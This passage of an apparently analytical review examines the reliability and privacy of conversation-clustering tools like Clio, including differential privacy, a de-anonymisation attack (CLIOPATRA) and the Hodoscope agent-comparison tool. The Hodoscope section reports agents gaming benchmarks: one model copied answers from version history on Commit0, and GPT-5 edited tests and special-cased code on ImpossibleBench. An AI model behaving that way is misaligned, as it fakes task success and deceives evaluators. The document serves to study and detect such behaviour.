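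Cohen and colleagues use a test that vague cluster names fail. A judge sees several conversations from one cluster and has to pick that cluster's description from a list. A name that would suit any cluster doesn't help the judge choose. The test draws the competing clusters at random, so they are often about quite different things. A company could check whether its cluster boundaries are meaningful by using only neighbouring clusters, which would make the test harder.

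### Rebuilding topics that were known in advance

Checking the stages separately can miss errors that build up between them, so Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio from end to end. They listed 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and theological questions, and had Claude generate narrower topics within each. Claude then wrote opening messages for the narrower topics, varying the length, tone and language, and continued the conversations as if answering real users. This produced 19,476 conversations, divided evenly among 15 languages. A second set of 19,488 covered 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs.

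Clio summarised the conversations and made its base clusters without access to the true topics. The researchers then gave it the true list of broad topics, and Claude assigned each base cluster to one of them. On the ordinary set, 94% of conversations ended up under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy by language ranged from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English. Accuracy on the concerning set was 84%.

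The 94% figure shows that Clio's base clusters rarely mix very different topics, and that the summaries keep enough information in all 15 languages to tell those topics apart. This is useful, especially for languages that no reviewer at the company reads.

The experiment is a much weaker test of whether Clio can discover topics, because the researchers supplied the correct ones. It also doesn't test the choice of k, the number of clusters. If each conversation had its own cluster, the experiment would only measure how well Claude sorts conversations into 20 listed topics, and accuracy might be just as high. Finally, it doesn't test whether Clio can find small patterns, because each broad topic had nearly a thousand conversations.

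The synthetic data was also easier to cluster than real data, because each conversation was generated as an example of one topic. The groups therefore existed before Clio was run, whereas a real conversation can include requests for both a spreadsheet formula and an email. Claude also wrote the conversations that it later summarised, and text from a model's own family may be unusually easy for it to summarise.

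Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy figure for concerning conversations partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the synthetic chats. They also note that some topics overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. This second explanation matters for real conversations, where topics normally overlap.

They then ran Clio on the same data without supplying any topics, and judged the results by eye. Most software questions went to a category about software development, and most health questions to one about health and fitness. But a significant share of the geopolitics questions went to "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Most requests for help with cheating at school or university went to a category about academic cheating, but the next largest group went to "conduct unethical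 scientific research or falsify results". A reader of that chart could mistake cheating by students for scientific fraud. This run is closer to how Clio actually works, but it has no accuracy figure.

Experiments on a related task suggest that synthetic data can be much easier to cluster than real data. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) had language models group descriptions of errors in machine-written text. When the descriptions were rewordings of a fixed list of error types, the groups matched the list with an adjusted Rand index of about 0.7. On real errors that people had grouped by hand, the index was only about 0.15. That is a very large drop, though the real sets had at most 38 errors each and another person might have grouped them differently.

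### The missing comparison between runs

None of Clio's validation figures compares two complete runs. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how closely the clusters match when the random seed, the number of clusters (k) or the embedding model changes. Later work nearly fills this gap.

Cohen and colleagues built their own version of Clio and ran it ten times at each of three target numbers of clusters. They report the average and spread of its quality scores but not whether the ten runs grouped the same conversations together, and ten quite different groupings could score equally well.

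The nearest published check is in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), an Anthropic study that matches conversations to O\*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks. In the main analysis, Claude assigned each conversation directly to a task. The researchers also clustered about 2.8 million conversations with Clio, assigned whole clusters to tasks, and repeated this at several levels of aggregation. The table gives the lowest correlation, at any level, between the resulting shares and those from the main analysis.

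| What the shares describe | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Single occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Single tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The two methods give similar results for broad categories but very different rankings for single tasks. The study attributes this partly to overlap in O\*NET, which lists "perform initial debugging procedures" separately from a nearly identical task about diagnosing network problems. The two samples also covered different dates and used different filters, so some of the disagreement may not be due to clustering.

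Direct assignment also becomes less reliable at finer levels. People who checked 150 conversations by hand found the assigned category acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% for single tasks. These conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, so they may not be typical.

This study doesn't vary the seed or the embedding model. *TRACE* varies both, on 2,139 actions by software teams. With new seeds, the 56 clusters agreed poorly with the original ones, at an adjusted Rand index of 0.27 to 0.31. The researchers then gave each new cluster the broad principle that most of its actions originally belonged to. About 71% of actions kept their principle, and 66% did when the embedding model changed instead. Even random clusters would leave some actions under the same principle, so stability is lower than those percentages. Still, as in the O\*NET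 study, the broad categories were more stable than the clusters beneath them.

Clio is probably no different. A finding that coding is a leading use of Claude is fairly reliable, but the exact size of a cluster about debugging network settings is much less so.

### Would a model choose the same categories again?

Even if the clusters stayed exactly the same, the language model could sort and name them differently. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured how much such answers vary. They gave eight recent models the same 100 customer comments and asked each of three questions ten times, such as what the main complaints were. Their measure, theme churn, compares the lists of themes from two runs. If the lists have K₁ and K₂ themes, and M themes appear in both, then

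$$\text{churn}=1-\frac{2M}{K_1+K_2}$$

Two lists of five themes with two in common have a churn of 0.6. Of the eight models, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest average churn, at 0.62, and the highest average was 0.88. So more than half of the themes typically changed between runs, even though the comments and the question were identical.

The exact numbers depend on when two names count as the same theme. Bagal and colleagues decided this by the similarity of the names' embeddings. In a second set of runs with Claude Fable 5, churn was 0.36 under a lenient rule and 0.81 under a strict one. Some of the apparent change is therefore only in wording, but rewording would also affect a dashboard that tracks themes by name.

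Bagal and colleagues also tried splitting 1,000 comments into ten batches, having a model find themes in each batch, and merging the results. Clio builds categories in a similar way, but from cluster names instead of raw comments. With the same model throughout, churn was 0.84 for the batches and 0.77 for a single prompt. It fell to 0.10 when the model could look up a stored list of themes and every comment was already labelled. In that setup, the counts for matching themes never changed. They acknowledge that rebuilding the stored list could bring the variation back, and that a stable answer can still be wrong.

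Fixed categories also help when models only have to sort clusters. In *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026), two language models separately sorted 21 clusters of comments into six given profiles or a noise category. They agreed with each other on 19 clusters, but one matched the study's own sorting on only 15 and the other on 16, so close agreement between models doesn't mean they agree with the researchers.

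Repeated revision may make open-ended naming more stable. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a system that builds a list of traits to distinguish the reasoning of different AI models, and revises the list over many rounds. In the early rounds, many traits appeared in only one or two of five runs. By the end, most groups of similar traits included traits from at least four runs. Clio revises its category names only once at each level, so the names have fewer chances to converge.

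Clustering runs often disagree most about data that fits no familiar category. One run of *Agentic Clustering* put 711 of 1,000 deliberately out-of-scope requests into named topics, such as general trivia and household tips, while another did so with only 109. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) groups descriptions of AI agents. When the researchers repeated the clustering with four other random seeds, 94% to 99% of the descriptions clustered in both runs stayed in the same category. When they also included descriptions that either run had left out as noise, the average agreement between clusterings fell from an adjusted Rand index of 0.97 to 0.71.

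Using language models to check the clusters can hide this weakness. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) compares human judges of disinformation clusters with a panel of eight model judges. Overall, the panel agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But on one test set, people marked 76 clusters as relevant but unlike any known narrative, and the panel unanimously recognised only 12. A safety team uses clustering to find things that aren't on its list, so it shouldn't leave this check to models alone.

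### From a suspicious cluster to a confirmed network

Clio has nevertheless helped Anthropic find real abuse. In each case that Tamkin and colleagues describe, Clio produced a suspicious cluster, and staff authorised to look at the accounts then determined whether there was abuse.

| What Clio showed | What the investigation established |
|---|---|
| Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic | The accounts were coordinated |
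| Many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play | The accounts were coordinated and systematically broke the rules |
| A few accounts produced heavy traffic that suggested violations | The accounts were reselling access to Claude |

Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases. It doesn't generally ban people for a single explicit conversation, but it removed the role-play accounts because of the coordination.

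Clio was useful here because it groups requests by meaning. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of these operations varied their text enough to escape a simple search for repeated strings. But unconnected people can also make similar requests, so the cluster alone couldn't confirm a network.

These successes don't show how often a suspicious cluster turns out to be innocent, because Tamkin and colleagues don't count the investigations that found nothing. The successes also can't show how many networks Clio missed. To find that out, someone would have to plant known campaigns in the data or compare Clio's results with abuse the company discovered in other ways.

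Anthropic used Clio to monitor activity before the 2024 US elections. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Some led to further Clio runs and limited manual review, and Anthropic removed some accounts. Most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. This showed that Clio can help enforce a known rule, but it is weak evidence that Clio finds harms nobody has thought of.

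### Finding a classifier's mistakes

Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a concern score to each of 500,000 random conversations from late October and early November 2024. Anthropic then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

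The disagreements between the flag rate and the concern score were more useful than their correlation. Where the flag rate was high and the concern score low, the classifiers might be raising false alarms. These clusters included requests for advice on the user's own CV, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. CVs contain a lot of personal information, which may have made these requests look like attempts to track someone.

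The classifiers might be missing violations where the concern score was high and the flag rate low. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster named "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", they flagged only 31% of conversations. They could have missed most of the violations, or the name could describe only the worst third of the cluster, with the rest harmless. The high average concern score favours the first explanation, but confirming it would require reading the conversations.

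Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as correct for this comparison. A model also assigns that score, so when the two systems disagree, the score may be wrong. Either system could misjudge a resume that contains a home address or a stalker's notes about someone's home address, because the two texts share features.

Averages can also hide errors completely. Suppose 20 of the 100 conversations in a cluster are harmful, and the classifier flags 20 harmless ones instead. The flag rate and the share of harmful conversations are both 20%, so the two measures agree perfectly even though the classifier is wrong about 40 conversations. The correlation of 0.71 measures agreement across clusters, and agreement about single conversations could be considerably worse.

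Clustering can still help find a classifier's mistakes even if the clusters aren't natural groups. If CVs confuse the classifier, almost any clustering that puts many CVs together will reveal the problem, whichever random seed the analyst uses. The team can use the clusters to decide where to look, then have reviewers label a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from that area to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

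## Privacy safeguards and what they remove from view

When Anthropic uses Clio for research rather than safety work, four safeguards limit what leaves the system. They protect users, but each one also removes evidence that readers would need to judge the clusters without access to the conversations.

### What each of Clio's safeguards removes

Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a person, a small group such as a village of 100 people, or an organisation such as a business with 15 staff.

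**Summaries without private details.** Clio's summarising model must leave out every proper noun, which can hide a coordinated campaign. Suppose the 500 chats in the earlier example all ask for invented complaints about the same rival firm. Without the firm's name, their summaries look like those of 500 people complaining about 500 different firms. The embedding model doesn't receive the name either, so it places the campaign's summaries closer to ordinary complaints than it would if the name were included. Safety runs skip the size minimums and the audit, but they probably still remove proper nouns, so they may have the same weakness.

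Clio drops clusters that have too few accounts or too few conversations. Suppose the minimums are 20 accounts and 50 conversations. A cluster of 3,000 fraudulent requests from a dozen accounts would not appear in the published results. A topic with 48 conversations in April and 52 in May would look new in May, although it grew by only 8%.

A large k can also split a common topic, like the fake reviews in the earlier example, into clusters that all fall below the minimum. Published results can't show that a rare use is absent, since Clio may have found it and dropped it. In its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic also merged some clusters that were too small to publish, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities.

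**Instructions to the naming model.** According to Tamkin and colleagues, the naming model is also told to leave out private information. The prompt in their appendix includes an instruction to choose specific names but none about privacy, although Anthropic may include one in the extra criteria it adds for each facet. A model that follows the privacy instruction has to choose a more general name whenever the most informative detail is also identifying.

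In a final audit, another model scores each cluster's name and description from 1 (could identify one person) to 5 (entirely general), and Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2. A score of 2 covers details that could identify a particular company, website or school. Clio could therefore remove a cluster about phishing emails that imitate one local bank because its description mentions the bank. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide important clusters, including some about public figures or organisations.

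### Anthropic's privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditing model at three stages on a sample of 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. It rated almost all cluster descriptions 5 and none 3 or below.

These figures depend on the auditing model being right. It correctly classified 98% of 1,237 cluster descriptions in a test. About half were real descriptions that Anthropic considered safe, and the rest were similar ones with fictional private details added. The test shows that the model recognises the kinds of private detail that Anthropic thought to add. Its mistakes can also remove evidence. If it wrongly rejected 2% of harmless clusters, a run with 10,000 clusters would lose about 200 of them.

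For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic also commissioned an outside audit. Researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters Anthropic was about to publish. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases. Both changes should improve privacy, but they will hide more small uses and make the remaining clusters harder to recognise.

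Anthropic's staff also reviewed the clusters by hand and withheld or edited some, including those that described how users got around its safeguards. In the Stanford study, they changed or withheld 1.9% of clusters, which held 4.28% of conversations, so these clusters were more than twice the average size. Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why, which is much better for readers than removing them silently.

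### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards rely on language models following instructions. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical guarantee that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation, such as the baker's. The results therefore reveal little about whether her conversation was in the dataset.

Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let x and x′ be any two datasets that differ by one conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

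$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta$$

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With δ at zero and an ε of 0.1, one conversation can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. This limit rises to 2.7 times for an ε of 1 and 148 times for an ε of 5.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the baker's conversation is in the data. After seeing the results, they could be at most 52% sure with an ε of 0.1, 73% with an ε of 1 and 99.3% with an ε of 5. These are worst-case limits, and a particular set of results may reveal much less.

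The guarantee still holds if a language model rewrites the private results, since the model works only from what the procedure has released. But the ε values add up over repeated releases, which weakens the guarantee. If a company published ten private runs on the same data, each with an ε of 1, so that readers could check how stable the results were, the total could reach 10.

### A count of 30 with noise

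The usual way to make a count private is to add random noise. *Urania* uses the discrete Laplace distribution, in which the probability of adding z is proportional to

$$e^{-|z|/b}$$

The noise scale b is the largest change the protected data can make to the count, divided by ε. One conversation changes a cluster's size by at most 1, so b is 1 when ε is 1. If the true count is 30, the noisy count then falls between 27 and 33 about 97% of the time.

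That protects a single conversation, but a user may have many. Protecting up to ten conversations per user at the same ε requires a noise scale of 10. The published count then differs from the true count of 30 by more than 10 in about 35% of runs. If the minimum is 25, the cluster disappears in about 29% of runs. A cluster of 3,000 would hardly be affected.

Noise also moves the cluster centres. A simple private version of k-means adds noise to the sum of the embeddings in a cluster before dividing by their number. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 768 coordinates, its total length is about √768, or 27.7. In a cluster of 30 conversations, this moves the centre by about 0.92, almost the average distance of 0.95 between summaries of different actions in *TRACE*. In a cluster of 3,000, it moves the centre by only 0.009. The centre of a small cluster can therefore move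 so far from its conversations that they join the nearest other clusters instead.

### How Urania works

*Urania* applies differential privacy to a system like Clio in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model turns the summary into numbers, as in Clio.
2. A private clustering algorithm produces noisy centres, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
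3. The system adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the highest.
5. A language model writes the cluster's name and description from those keywords alone.

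The list of keywords can also be private, in which case a word gets onto it only if enough conversations share it, again after adding noise to the count. This stops the system from publishing a word that only one user wrote, but the words for a new kind of misuse may also be missing.

In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The system without formal privacy put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". *Urania* put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", and the paper suggests that "Russian" may not have been on the list.

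Small clusters can also get the wrong keywords by chance. In the strictest setting tested, the noise added to each keyword count has a scale of 5. Suppose 20 of a cluster's 30 conversations share a keyword. On average, about two of the roughly 200 irrelevant keywords will have a noisy count of 20 or more. In the loosest setting, where the scale is 1, this would almost never happen.

Noise can even push an empty cluster over the size threshold. The system then gives it random keywords, because skipping it would reveal that it was empty. This should be rare if the threshold is high, but a published topic may be one that nobody discussed, whereas a Clio cluster contains at least some conversations.

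### What the guarantee costs

The researchers compared *Urania* with Simple-Clio, their simplified version of Clio, on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They treated Simple-Clio's topics as correct and measured what share of them *Urania* also found. The total ε in the table is the sum of the values for clustering, keywords, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of Simple-Clio's topics found | How often a model judge preferred *Urania*'s summary |
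|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not reported |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

An ε of 5 is a weak formal guarantee, since it allows a factor of 148, yet even at that level *Urania* misses 92% of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the loosest setting to 300 in the strictest. Between the two loosest settings it fell by only 11%, while the share of topics found fell by 36%. The paper suggests that the private clustering may systematically exclude certain kinds of conversation, but the tests can't identify which kinds, and a safety team would need to know.

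The missing 9% in the version without noise must have another cause, perhaps the keywords or ordinary variation between runs. Comparing two runs of Simple-Clio would have helped to distinguish between these causes.

The judge's preference for *Urania* is consistent with the loss of topics, because the judge compared two summaries of one conversation, and topics missing from the list as a whole didn't affect the result. Both systems' summaries were also poor, averaging below 1.4 out of 5 when a model graded them separately.

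The researchers also tested how easily a detector could tell from the summaries whether a dataset of 100 conversations contained a particular sensitive one. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the detector scored 0.58 for Simple-Clio and 0.53 for *Urania* with an ε of 21. With only 200 runs, chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the test is weak evidence for either system.

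### Leaks through cluster descriptions

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, January 2026) tests whether cluster descriptions repeat private text. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations, planted made-up identifying details such as email addresses in about 60% of them, and grouped the conversations into 54 clusters. When the descriptions quoted example conversations, they leaked at least one planted detail for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%). Only 2.8% of all planted details leaked, because each description quoted only a few conversations.

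Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and automatically removing identifying text together reduced the leaks to zero. This is weak evidence for the safeguards, because the removal rules included patterns for the planted details themselves. Clio also rewrites conversations instead of quoting them, so the 96.2% is a poor guide to its own leak rate.

The defence cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%, but those 32 still held about 93% of the planted details. If the details were spread evenly, the missing clusters held only about 7% of the conversations. A privacy filter can therefore remove a large share of the topics while appearing to remove little data. The average coherence of the published clusters rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.662, because it no longer included the removed clusters.

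*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), which first appeared in March, is a more serious challenge because it tests a deliberate attack. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and tried to learn the illness mentioned in each of 100 artificial medical chats, which were mixed with 1,000 public ones. The attacker knew each person's age, gender and one symptom. A language model that guessed from those facts alone was right 22% of the time.

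With Claude models in the copy of Clio, the best attack was right 39% of the time. A more cautious version answered in 17% of cases but was always right. With Qwen models, the cautious version answered in 65% of cases and was right 98% of the time. Larger datasets gave more protection. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the cautious version succeeded for 2% of people, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

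Clio's auditing model flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the attack had extracted an illness, and gave more than half of them the top privacy score. The typical rationale was that they contained no names or locations. The model's 98% accuracy in Anthropic's test therefore doesn't carry over to combinations of ordinary facts that can identify someone.

Annamalai and colleagues also tested *Urania* as a defence. With Claude models, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 48% at an ε of 25, and to 65% at an ε of 50. With Qwen models, an ε of 50 gave no protection on this measure. Part of the protection came from *Urania* sometimes publishing an unrelated illness at random, which misleads an attacker but would equally mislead a researcher counting illnesses.

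Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk when the researchers reported it, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its August 2026 threat model, Anthropic considers attackers who add their own conversations to the data. It calls this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward", partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance, and that the Imperial College audit didn't cover such attackers.

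Anthropic has the better argument about how likely an attack is. The victim's conversation also has to be in the sample, and a study that draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million has a 1 in 400 chance of including it. But *CLIOPATRA* undermines the idea that several imperfect safeguards make up for each other's weaknesses, since one attack got past all of them. Someone who can add conversations could also make a topic look larger or create a new cluster, which Anthropic treats as a problem for research integrity, not privacy.

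### What outsiders cannot check

Details that would help a reader verify a cluster could often expose someone. Example conversations would show whether a cluster's name fits, and the number of accounts would show whether a few heavy users produced most of the cluster. The embeddings would let outsiders rerun the clustering, but they also preserve much of each summary's meaning.

The researchers in the 2026 pilot received only cluster names, descriptions and sizes, so they couldn't rerun the clustering with another seed or embedding model, or count the conversations near a cluster boundary. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

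Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams tested theirs on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. In the Oxford study, Anthropic withheld all the results for one question because it strongly suspected the wording had made them misleading.

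### Checks inside a secure environment

Clio already processes conversations in a restricted environment. If Anthropic tested the stability of the clusters there, outsiders could learn the results without receiving any conversations. An outside researcher could specify twenty new seeds, two other embedding models, and runs with half and double the number of clusters, and Anthropic would release only the agreement scores. The researcher would still have to trust that Anthropic had run the tests as specified.

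Google has developed technology that could reduce the need for that trust. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google analyses the use of AI features on people's devices, and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) presents the underlying system. A language model reads the data inside a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware designed to keep even the machine's operator from seeing the data. The system adds noise for differential privacy before it releases any totals. Outsiders can verify how the system processes the data, according to *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026).

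The same approach could let outsiders verify a stability test, although the current system is small. In slides for the talk, Tandon reports an ε of 1 for each user when the system discovers new labels, which is a much stronger guarantee than any in *Urania*'s comparison. But the system runs a model with only 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors, and handles up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. A sample of 250,000 conversations would need several batches, and the system would have to process all of them again for every test that changes the summary prompt.

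Agreement scores would also need some protection. One conversation can occasionally change how k-means groups the rest, so even a single score could depend on one person's data. This risk is far smaller than the risk of publishing the embeddings, and rounding the scores would reduce it further, but only adding enough noise would give a formal privacy guarantee.

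## Comparing models, groups of users and periods

Even if conversations form a continuum, a company can learn a lot by comparing two groups of them. Suppose every request lies on a line from pure spreadsheet work at 0 to pure workplace email at 1. Free users' requests spread evenly along the line, with a density of 1. Paying users' requests become steadily more common towards the email end, with a density of 0.5 + x at point x. Neither set has a gap or a separate group, so any border between "spreadsheets" and "emails" is arbitrary. With the border at t, the shares on the email side are

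$$\text{free: } 1-t \qquad\qquad \text{paying: } (1-t)\left(1+\frac{t}{2}\right)$$

The paying users' share is larger for every border between 0 and 1, but the size of the difference depends on the border. With the border at 0.5, the shares are 62.5% for paying users and 50% for the other group. At 0.9, they are 14.5% and 10%.

Comparing free and paying users also avoids the circularity of testing clusters on the data that formed them, because the labels "free" and "paying" come from account records. An analyst can shuffle these labels among users many times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one. All of a user's requests should keep the same label in each shuffle, because one person's requests tend to be alike.

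### How Hodoscope compares agents

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, applied this idea to AI agents in April. They reasoned that misbehaviour is often distinctive. One model may cheat on a test in a way that others don't, or a model may do something on one test that it never does elsewhere. Their tool looks for such differences in six steps:

1. A language model summarises each action (a single tool call) in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The prompt forbids names of files and software libraries, so that searching for a function looks the same in any project.
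2. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
3. t-SNE places the actions of all the groups on one flat map. To stop large groups from dominating the layout, the tool temporarily duplicates actions from smaller ones.
4. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map. It puts a small smooth hill on every action and adds the hills up, scaling the total so that group size doesn't matter.
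5. It subtracts the average density of the other groups.
6. It ranks the group's actions for a person to read.

With K groups, the density difference for group g at point p is

$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where f̂ is the estimated density. If three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point, the difference for the first model is 0.30 − 0.03, or 0.27. The map shows such a region in red, and a reviewer can click on its points to read the original actions.

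The ranking starts with the action in the most distinctive region. Each remaining action's score is its distance from the nearest action already on the list, multiplied by a weight based on its density difference. Near-copies of the first action therefore score close to zero, so the reviewer soon sees something different.

t-SNE's false islands do less harm here than they do when someone reads the map for clusters. If two models behaved alike, their actions would fall on a false island in about the same proportions, and the subtraction would leave little. The map can still hide a real difference by mixing isolated actions in with ordinary ones.

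### What the comparisons found

The new discovery concerned Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a software library. The test's designers had left each project's version history in place, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and found that MiniMax-M2.5 used commands for reading the history unusually often. They examined some of those actions and found the model copying the answers.

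They told the test's maintainers, who removed the history and ran the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. This is strong evidence that the model had been copying, and it doesn't depend on the map. Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points. All the scores are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests the test has 16 tasks, so those four models probably each solved two fewer tasks. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of those losses.

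The tool also led the researchers back to two problems that others already knew about:

- **ImpossibleBench** gives agents tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Compared with its behaviour on the ordinary versions, GPT-5 showed several separate concentrations of cheating, such as editing the tests and adding code for special cases.
- **SWE-bench** asks agents to fix software faults. An outdated setup had let the model iQuest-Coder-V1 see future fixes in the version history. Only 79 of its 4,006 actions used the main command for reading that history, but they formed a visible patch on the map.

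The SWE-bench case is the better test. Zhong had helped create ImpossibleBench, and the team had tuned the summary prompt on ordinary actions from that benchmark, but they did not tune it on SWE-bench or Commit0.

### How much reading the ranking saves

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching one that was definitely misbehaviour. The table gives the average position of that action over ten random seeds, with the standard deviation where the position varied.

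| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Without subtracting other groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Without any use of density | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| With weaker models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

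Finding misbehaviour with Hodoscope took 6 to 23 times less reading than going through actions in random order. But the subtraction, the tool's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, Commit0 and SWE-bench, looking first at whatever the suspect model did most worked almost as well. Misbehaviour made up 1.1% of the suspect model's actions on ImpossibleBench, compared with 3.3% on SWE-bench and 17.3% on Commit0, so the subtraction may matter most when misbehaviour is less common.

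For the HDBSCAN row, the researchers used this density-based algorithm to cluster the other groups' actions, then ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they fitted the clusters. They used the known answers to pick the best minimum cluster size for each test, which was 128 for Commit0, 256 for ImpossibleBench and 2 for SWE-bench. An analyst searching for an unknown problem would have no way to choose between 256 and 2. Even with this help, HDBSCAN did worse than a random order on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues explain that HDBSCAN can't tell a one-off oddity from a pattern that the model repeats.

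Each seed used a new random half of the actions and a new t-SNE map, but the summaries and embeddings stayed fixed. The standard deviations therefore don't include any variation from regenerating the summaries. The row for weaker models gives some indication of this variation. It uses a summarising model and an embedding model from 2024, and the results barely change. However, all the summaries followed the same prompt, and a prompt that left out the purpose of an action might do much worse.

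The ranks also rest on the assumption that the reviewer recognises the problem on seeing it. A person or a model could miss it, because reading a project's history is normal behaviour for a programmer. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such action from SWE-bench, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they described the known exploit.

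Behaviour that all the models share won't stand out. If all 15 models had copied from the history equally often, every density difference would have been zero. If five of them had a density of 0.30 in that region and the others none, each of the five would still have a difference of about 0.21. Very rare behaviour is also hard to see, since a single run may not produce enough actions to form a visible patch. Many distinctive patterns are harmless, such as a preference for one way of finding bugs.

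Once people have found a pattern, they can describe it to an automated monitor. The researchers added six examples of cheating to a monitor's prompt and measured the chance that it would rate a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one. For GPT-4o-mini the chance rose from 62% to 68%, but for the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini it fell from 97% to 93%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of cheating runs, down from 86% without the examples. The examples may have made it focus less on other kinds of cheating, so a company should test such a change before relying on it.

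### When the groups differ in something else

Two groups can look different because of the people they talk to or the tasks they receive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests whether failed runs of a customer-service agent can be spotted by how far the embedding of their text lies from those of successful runs. When GPT-4o played the customer, a failed run looked more unusual than a successful one 80.5% of the time. When another model played the customer, this fell to 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, although the agent was the same.

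Even conversation length can distort a comparison. In the main set of runs, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones for airline tasks but slightly shorter for retail tasks. An analyst comparing failures with successes could easily find a cluster that looks like failure behaviour but only reflects conversation length.

Companies face the same problem when they compare their own models, because users choose between them. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic reports that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Comparing all Opus conversations with all the rest would therefore partly mean comparing programmers with students. Assigning users to models at random would solve this.

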